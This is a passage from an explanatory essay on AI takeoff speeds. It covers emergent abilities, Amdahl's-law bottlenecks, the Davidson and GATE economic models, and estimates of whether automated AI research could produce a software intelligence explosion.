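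| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The right-hand column seems to show a sudden breakthrough even though the left-hand column shows steady learning. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared. The jump in usefulness can still be real, because an accountant can't use an answer with one wrong digit. Partial-credit scores are valuable mainly as a warning that models will soon be accurate enough to use.

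Later work found that the scoring did not fully explain the jumps. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models stayed at the level of chance until their predictions reached a certain quality and then began to improve, even when the scoring gave partial credit. This resembles the chain-reaction view in that the underlying improvement was smooth but the results had a threshold. However, the threshold appeared on particular tests, and passing it did not make the models good at everything.

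Coding has improved more gradually than some people expected. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky predicted "various jumps" in the ability of coding assistants, while Christiano expected them to improve in small steps until they sped up programming a great deal. METR's time horizons fit Christiano's prediction better.

The biggest recent change came in 2024 with reasoning training. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people that AGI was close. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate is a threefold speed-up. At that pace, one year brings three years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity of only two years by AI Impacts' method. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes AI as having become a little more useful every month.

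High-temperature superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance at relatively warm temperatures. AI Impacts found that their discovery in the 1980s caused a jump and also raised the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Reasoning training, by comparison, seems mainly to have raised the rate of progress. It also helped most in maths and programming, whereas a threshold in general intelligence should have raised other skills just as clearly.

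### What would count as evidence

| What to watch | Expected if there is a threshold | Expected if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in unrelated fields | Many rise sharply together, even in fields that developers neglected | Fields improve at different rates, fastest where developers train models most |
| Early forms of continual learning | Nearly useless until they work fully | Somewhat useful, and better with each model |
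| Reinventing a science that developers left out of the training data | Models get nowhere until one suddenly succeeds, and it can do the same in other sciences | Each new model gets a bit further |
| Existing trends | Several unrelated ones break at once | Most continue, or bend one at a time |

So far, scores, memory and trends have mostly matched the predictions in the right-hand column. Leaving a whole science out of a model's training data would test Ruthenis's theory more directly, but it would be expensive because developers would have to train a large model specially. They would also have to choose the science carefully. A model could piece together a small field from neighbouring ones, and nearly all people would fail to reinvent a large one, even though they are generally intelligent by Ruthenis's definition.

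Steady progress is much better evidence against thresholds that AI should already have passed than against one further ahead. Models have reached expert level in coding and much of mathematics without suddenly becoming expert at everything else, so neither skill seems to bring full generality. The ability to learn a job over several months is still a plausible threshold, because AI has not yet shown that it can do this.

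## How unautomated tasks limit the speed-up

A gap in AI's abilities can hold back progress even if general intelligence has no natural threshold. Most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so when AI does only some of them, the people who do the rest limit how fast the work gets done. An AI that writes code in seconds saves a research team little time if the team then spends a week deciding what to test next.

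### The arithmetic of a partly automated project

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. AI takes over work that used to fill 90 of those days and does it 100 times as fast, so that part now takes 0.9 days. The rest still takes 10 days. The whole project therefore takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about nine. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, the general formula is

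speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI does 90 percent of the work at 100 times human speed and humans do the rest, the whole job gets done about 9 times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that speed-up only to 10, while giving it half of the remaining work at its original speed would raise it to about 17. If the AI already does 99 percent of the work, automating the last 1 percent doubles the speed-up from about 50 to 100.

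Passing a narrow threshold can have less effect than people expect. If coding takes half the time in a research project, an Automated Coder can at most double the project's pace, however good it is.

The formula assumes that the project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but people change the mix when one part starts to take much less effort. A team that can produce code with almost no effort might build ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build, and its speed-up could then be larger than the formula predicts.

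### When one task can make up for another

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, tasks are like car parts, and extra wheels are useless without extra engines. As σ rises, a surplus of one task makes up for more of a shortage of another. At 1 or above, doing an unlimited amount of some tasks would be enough for unlimited output. Below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite as long as people still have to do some of them.

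Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a range for the gain when AI takes over a share x of tasks. People can move to the tasks that are left, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If AI merely keeps up on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does an unlimited amount of its own tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

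Davidson's best guess corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, which gives an exponent of 3. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a σ of 0.3, which gives an exponent of about 1.4. The table applies the formula to both values.

| Share of tasks AI does | Gain if AI only keeps up | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.3 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 8 times |
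| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 1,000,000 times |

Both values of σ are below 1, so they describe an economy with bottlenecks. If AI does 90 percent of tasks, the lower value allows a 27-fold gain and the higher value allows a thousandfold gain.

The evidence for either value is thin. Davidson calls the data behind the estimate only weakly relevant. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between labour and capital, and another study estimated 0.7 for American manufacturing. Neither estimate measures how well advanced AI's work on some tasks could make up for a shortage of people on others.

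### Weak links in economic growth

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. They calculate that if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share paid for thinking work, would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

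These calculations hold the output of every other task fixed, so they leave out what workers freed by automation could produce elsewhere. In a simple economy where labour is the only input, spreading those workers over the remaining two-thirds of tasks would raise the gain from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation producing new ideas, which make machines better, which leads to more automation. In one version, machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have across American business. Incomes in 2060 are then only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

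In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

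In the slower version, economies that will eventually automate everything look the same for about 75 years as ones that never will, so steady growth is weak evidence against a later surge.

The historical figures behind the simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Halving the resulting rate of automation lowered their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

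*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to differing beliefs about weak links. The timing of automation also matters. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones does.

Bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but don't protect against its harms in the same way. An AI may need a broad range of abilities to be a useful worker but only one to be dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can ruin a whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

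### A late surge or steady growth

Suppose AI takes over another 10 percent of all work each year, and output rises only by the minimum factor of 1/(1 − x).

| Year | Share of work AI does | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 6 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times |
| 10 | 100% | People no longer limit it |

Even if AI takes over the same share of work every year, most of the growth in output comes at the end. When AI does 90 percent of the work, a company of 100 people can produce what 1,000 people used to. Once AI can do the last tenth, even if only at human speed, the company can add workers by running more copies of the AI, and its output is then limited by the number of chips it has.

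The uneven-skills argument is another reason to expect a late surge. Just as the first self-driving cars may notice bicycles much better than people do, the first AI that can fully replace a researcher might read, calculate and write code far better than any person. Those strengths could all take effect at once.

AI Impacts answers that one kind of system often replaces another, and that this rarely causes large jumps. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can replace them. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that people can't use every strength this way. For example, a computer's fast reactions are of little use while a person has to steer.

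Christiano made the best-known case for steady growth in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated. Christiano argues that it is usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and that an AI slightly worse than AGI would have almost as big an impact. Christiano therefore expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before AGI arrives. The essay predicts that takeoff will be slow by Christiano's four-year doubling test, and that world output will double over eight years before it first doubles in two. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

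The ten-year example meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff because output doubles between years 2 and 6, before it first doubles within a single year, between years 8 and 9. If AI instead automated half of all work each year, output would double in the first year, with no four-year doubling before it. People would do the unautomated tasks in both cases, so whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how quickly AI automated them.

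Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* takes a position between the two sides, based on how long each doubling of world output takes compared with the one before. Christiano's best guess was that each would take about half as long as the last. Davidson expects one or two to take a third or a quarter as long, and puts the chance that one will take less than an eighth as long at more than 20 percent. None of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before it.

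### Large prizes and competition with people

Automating the last remaining tasks could be worth an enormous amount of money. A system that could do almost all the tasks would then earn far less than one that could do them all, which could make the change sudden. AI Impacts expects investment to reduce this effect, as in its gun example, because companies will spend much of the expected gain on automating those last tasks.

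That reply holds only if investors can foresee the payoff and more spending speeds up progress. Extra spending might not help much if closing the last gap requires a new idea. A jump in the technology also matters to anyone worried about what an AI could do, even if buyers gain little from it.

By a similar argument, an AI slightly worse than a human lawyer might get no work, while one slightly better might take the whole market. Since people do so much of the world's work, overtaking them could have a larger effect than overtaking an older machine.

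AI Impacts replies that people's skills vary widely, so AI overtakes some people long before others. How far AI is ahead of or behind people also varies by task. A sharp threshold is more likely when an employer must choose between a person and an AI for a whole job. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if evidence showed that people differ very little in some important ability.

Price also makes the threshold less sharp, because clients may accept an AI lawyer that is worse than a human one but costs almost nothing. But the change could still be fast, even though human skill varies widely. If AI went from the level of a weak lawyer to that of an excellent one in a year, most lawyers would have little time to adjust.

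### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's model estimates how many years AI will take to become able to do the tasks. It starts with how much more effective compute is needed to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks than one that could readily do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 to 100 million times seems plausible.

The evidence on the size of this gap is indirect. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100. Jobs are also hard to redesign around partial automation, so an AI may need to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before it can readily do part of it, which suggests a smaller gap. The gap would be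 larger if the hardest tasks required training AI on projects that last months.

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the money spent on the largest training run. In the simplest estimate of its growth, AI doesn't help with research, and effective compute roughly triples each year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap then takes about eight years.

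| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median over many combinations of inputs | 3 years |

AI's contribution to its own development shortens takeoff from 12 years to five, because software and hardware improve faster as AI automates more tasks, and a richer economy can spend more on training. The median is even shorter, partly because some combinations of inputs make AGI fairly easy to train. If AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as existing systems have, the gap can't be a factor of 10,000.

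The model also includes physical bottlenecks. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines or buildings would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the corresponding bottleneck is the computing power available for experiments.

If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a faster takeoff means that AGI arrives later. A small gap makes takeoff fast, but it also means that AI can do few tasks until shortly before AGI, so AI helps researchers less along the way.

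Newer inputs change the results considerably. The post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times. Without any help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take ten years at the old rate and less than four at the new one. The post also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³², because AI could already do perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the tasks in AI research.

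That second change also lowers the maximum size of the gap. Davidson thought 10²⁷ operations would not be enough for an AI to do 20 percent of tasks, which limits the gap to less than a factor of a billion under the old requirement and less than a factor of 100,000 under the new one.

With both changes, the model predicted full automation in about 2030, rather than Davidson's median of 2043. The post's aggressive scenario gave 2026, which was too early, and its conservative scenario gave 2035. Changing two inputs moved the forecast by thirteen years, so the model is more useful for showing what a forecast depends on than for predicting the year.

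The model also assumes that AI's abilities improve continuously as research effort grows, so its results aren't evidence about whether those abilities will jump. Davidson widened the range of results by judgement to allow for jumps and for delays in training and deploying AI, but the middle estimate stayed at about three years. The simulations gave a 10 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of one longer than 12.5 years. Davidson's adjusted figures were 0.3 and 20 years.

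### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) combines Davidson's compute gap with a fuller account of the economy. In its model, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If AI can do 20 percent of tasks now and needs 10,000 times as much compute to do them all, each tenfold step adds another 20 percent. With the minimum gain of 1/(1 − x), the first step raises output by a third, from 1.25 to 1.67 times its original level, and the third step doubles it, from 2.5 to 5 times.

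GATE also calculates how many "digital workers" AI companies can run on each task by dividing the computing power assigned to the task by the amount needed to do one person's share of it. By default, people in the model move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do. If they can't move, the remaining tasks limit output more.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent. A growth explosion in GATE can therefore happen before AI can do every task. The model's setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, close to Davidson's and twice that of Jones and Tonetti.

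Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure whether full automation is possible, and workers can't change tasks. With all three in place, the economy still grew by 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation.

Some of GATE's results are wrong. Its default settings give 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Adding the first two obstacles reduced this only to about 15 percent of output, still far more than investors spent.

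This difference bears on AI Impacts' argument that a large expected payoff will attract investment early and so make progress more gradual. The planner in GATE knows what full automation would be worth and invests accordingly, years in advance. Real investors have been much more cautious. Either the payoff is smaller or harder to reach than GATE assumes, or investors have underestimated it and a surge could still surprise them.

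Potlogea and Ho note that some critics think GATE overstates the speed-up, while others think it understates it. The model leaves out the robots that AI would need for manual work and the time businesses take to adopt new technology, so its estimates could be too high. They could also be too low, because it leaves out advances in technologies other than AI and doesn't let AI improve its own software very quickly without huge growth in the rest of the economy.

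### Broad automation or automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think AI will speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

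They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, because research requires a wide range of abilities. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and directing long studies. On this view, highly visible automation across the economy would come before any explosion in science, giving people years of warning.

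*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* replies that AI research may be one of the first remote jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive AI could be worth using in their place. The work is lightly regulated, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Mistakes also do less harm in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The post adds that automating a few strategic fields could increase a country's power more than automating the whole economy, even if it added less to growth.

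AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so medical science is a poor guide to it. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast by October 2026, which also suggests that AI can greatly speed up this field before it takes over most ordinary jobs. But Erdil and Barnett's claim about the order of events concerns full automation, and AI is still bad at designing useful evaluations and at other research tasks that depend on judgement.

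## How automated AI research could feed on itself

Suppose AI learns to do the remaining research tasks, so that a company no longer needs people for any part of AI research. The AI would then look for better software, meaning everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, such as training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. Better software makes AI more capable and means it needs less computing power to run, so the same chips can do more research, which improves the software again. If this keeps accelerating progress without new hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

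Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea now usually called recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that people define the term in very different ways, although everyone agrees that it involves feedback. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

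Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might work slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people until their software improved.

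### When the loop accelerates and when it fizzles

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and every paper represents the same amount of progress. After two papers, an AI needs half as much computing power, so two AIs can run on the same chips. The table compares two versions of what happens next.

| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
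|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more. Real software would reach some limit, but taken literally, the explosion produces infinitely efficient software after eight months, because 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on adds up to 8.

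Human history includes a similar acceleration. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways of farming it.

### The condition for acceleration

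Economists who study research measure its returns with a number, r. Here, r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

If r is 1.2, one doubling of software requires 1/1.2 doublings of total research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling of software therefore needs 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. The automated workforce is twice as productive by then, so the work takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. In general,

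time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

This simple version assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In reality, they may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for computing power. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this with a standard growth model. With computing power fixed, it reduces to

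growth rate of software = constant × L^p × S^(−β)

Here S is the level of software and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. p measures how much the pace responds to extra thinking, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to S, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(p − β). This rate rises as software improves if p is greater than β. Since r equals p/β in this model, that is again the condition that r is above 1. Each doubling now takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, which reduces to the simpler formula when p is 1.

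Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for p is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by about 23 percent. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes 30 days and r stays constant.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last, p = 1 | Tenth doubling, p = 1 | Each doubling compared with the last, p = 0.3 | Tenth doubling, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 435 days | 1.09 times as long | 67 days |
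| 1 | The same | 30 days | The same | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 11 days | 0.97 times as long | 22 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 11 hours | 0.87 times as long | 9 days |

Therefore, r determines whether progress accelerates, and p strongly affects how quickly it accelerates. The AI Futures Model, which treats coding separately from research taste, has its own condition for acceleration.

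### Estimating r

Nobody can measure r for automated researchers yet, but past human research gives some indication. Eth and Davidson rely most on a 2024 analysis of image recognition by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. It compared how fast training became more efficient with how fast research effort grew, measured by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

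The same kind of analysis gave 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These fields are less relevant to today's AI, but the values vary so much that it is risky to assume one field's value applies to another.

Even a precise figure for image recognition would need several adjustments. Davidson and Houlden adjust theirs in five steps.

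| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition estimate | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to try new methods | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

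The resulting r is only just above 1, and it is very sensitive to each guess. For example, small machine-learning experiments suggest that the first adjustment should be about 1.7, which gives an r of 1.02 if the rest of the method is unchanged. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, which gives an r of 1.5. An adjustment of 1.5 would lower r to 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

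The measure of research effort is also crude, because the average author of a paper may have become more or less productive over the years. More seriously, computing power was growing too, so progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments.

Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware, and 0.5 to 2 afterwards. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress. Davidson and colleagues put it at about 50 percent. These estimates come from overlapping groups of authors who use much of the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for rapid self-improvement depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders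 haven't adequately supported.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far and how fast such an explosion would go. They ran many simulations, drawing four uncertain inputs from wide ranges. Each simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 copies that are equally able and think 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power constant from then on.

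| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year in 57 percent of the simulations, and within four months in 41 percent. In 18 percent, it produced ten years of progress within one year. Even three years of progress would be a very large change, since three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT and another three separated ChatGPT's first model from o3. This progress would also start from AI that can already do a whole company's research.

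"Three years of progress" here counts the gains from both software and computing power, which Davidson and Houlden assume have contributed equally in recent years. Software alone must therefore make six years' worth of its usual progress. They also assume software has been doubling every three months, so six years is 24 doublings. An eightfold speed-up reduces the doubling time to about 11 days, so 24 doublings would take nine months if the pace held steady.

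The three-year result doesn't require any acceleration after the initial speed-up, because a sixfold speed-up that lasted a year would be enough. About 60 percent of the range that Davidson and Houlden use for the initial speed-up is at least sixfold. By coincidence, about 60 percent of their range for r is above 1. Their headline figure is close to both percentages, but it is not the probability that progress will accelerate.

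The initial speed-up therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as r. Davidson and Houlden's growth model gives a factor of 15, the product of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from having each think 30 times as fast. In a small survey, five AI researchers' direct guesses implied a factor of about 10, but their guesses about separate sources of improvement implied a factor of 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

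A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that much of this rests on guesses from five lab employees, and that the formal presentation could lead readers to overestimate the evidence. The criticism is fair, although Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in its exact numbers. The model's most useful result is that one year could bring several years of progress without any extreme assumption. Fitting 30 years of progress into one would require either vast room for improvement or a completely new approach to AI.

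### Faster progress without acceleration

Automation can speed up AI research even if r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly similar to the current growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together.

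An r slightly below 1 and one slightly above it also produce similar growth at first. If the first doubling takes a month and p is 1, software doubles about 10 times in the first year with an r of 0.95 and about 15 times with an r of 1.05. The gap becomes enormous only if r stays at those values for longer.

These examples hold computing power fixed, which is unrealistic unless governments or companies stop buying chips. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much full automation would speed up progress if computing power kept growing at a constant exponential rate and there was no software intelligence explosion.

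The first source of the speed-up in the calculator is that automated researchers multiply and improve faster than human ones. Suppose the human research workforce doubles once a year and computing power doubles twice a year. If each doubling of computing power also doubles automated research labour, this labour grows twice as fast as human labour did. If experiments grow with computing power and matter as much as labour, automation raises the growth of total research input from an average of 1.5 doublings a year to 2, so software improves a third faster.

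The feedback loop then adds to this. Let r_cog be the number of times software doubles when the amount of thinking doubles and the number of experiments stays the same. Each extra bit of software progress makes the researchers better and so produces r_cog as much progress again, which produces r_cog² as much, and so on. The total is

1 + r_cog + r_cog² + … = 1 / (1 − r_cog)

An r_cog of 0.5 doubles the pace, which in the example would raise the speed-up from 1.33 to about 2.7. An r_cog of 0.9 multiplies the pace by ten. The sum grows without limit as r_cog approaches 1, the point at which lasting acceleration begins.

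Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half continues at its usual rate, total progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3). METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was already about that high, although AI had automated only part of the research there. This suggests that Davidson's figure is too low, unless some of Anthropic's gain is temporary.

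In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, expects better coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress. Lambert thinks AI is helping to improve itself but doesn't expect this to lead to a fast takeoff.

### Experiments and computing power

Better software increases the number and quality of automated researchers but not the number of chips, so millions of these researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

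With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power. Eth and Davidson suggest that if someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. A large automated workforce could check every experiment for mistakes before it runs, choose the most informative ones and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

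Cheaper experiments won't help as much if the important ones always need models close to the size of the best current one. As AI improves, GPT-3 may become too weak for experiments on it to reveal anything useful, and the cost of studying larger models may use up the savings.

The speed-up from automated research depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If the elasticity is instead 0.67, and thinking and experiments currently matter equally, even an infinite number of researchers could raise total research input only fourfold until experiments became cheaper. That limit would rule out much of the range they use for the initial speed-up.

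Direct evidence is scarce. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenth as much computing power would slow their progress by about 40 percent, which suggests that they could adapt fairly well. But these were guesses about losing computing power while the number of researchers stayed the same, which is quite different from a 900-fold increase in thinking with the same computing power.

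The loop might also increase computing power, since AI could design better chips and robots could build more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip design alone would have about a 65 percent chance of sustaining acceleration once AI had automated it, and chip production about 80 percent. When loops operate together, their r values add up, so all three combined have about a 90 percent chance. The chip loops would probably take longer to start, though, because factories take time to build.

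### Training time and scale

The largest training runs take months. If each new AI has to finish training before it can help build the next one, each cycle of improvement takes at least that long.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they will fit into eight months. Shortening every run leaves less of the gain for improving the AI, so progress accelerates more slowly. But when Davidson and Houlden included this effect in their simulations, the chance of three years of progress within one year changed by only about one percentage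 point.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the time each cycle of the loop takes as more important. It finds that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless this cycle time quickly shrinks towards zero, which makes runaway growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress could still be faster than exponential. Suppose each new generation of AI takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Capability would rise about a thousandfold in a year, but it would never become infinite. A minimum training time could therefore keep the most extreme forecasts from coming true while still allowing fast progress over the next few years.

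Fixed hardware would also remove an easy source of discoveries. When computers become much larger, researchers can try methods that nobody could have tested before, and the first to do so may find improvements quickly. Davidson and Houlden estimate this effect by comparing two studies of image recognition. One found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. The other measured only the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Based on this comparison, Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 3 to 1.7.

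The second study may slightly exaggerate the problem. The hardware needed to reach a fixed level of performance shrinks as methods improve, so the study doesn't show what researchers could do with large computers that stay the same size. Companies would probably keep adding chips anyway. But the reduction is large, and without it r would be about 2.1.

### How far software can improve

Hardware limits what software can do. No program could make a pocket calculator reason like a physicist, for example. So r must eventually fall to zero, but it is an open question how much software can improve before then.

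Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations in its first 30 years and that training the first AI able to automate research might take 10²⁸, so matching human learning efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think AI could go much further, because brains get little data for their size. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections between neurons but only about 10⁹ seconds in which to learn, and people spend most of that time on things unrelated to their jobs. Davidson and Houlden put the total room for improvement at between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold.

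They call this range a massive uncertainty and admit it involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's data show a 100-fold improvement in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 over three years, and include no examples of much larger gains. If the limit is only a thousandfold improvement, the loop will run out of improvements soon after it starts.

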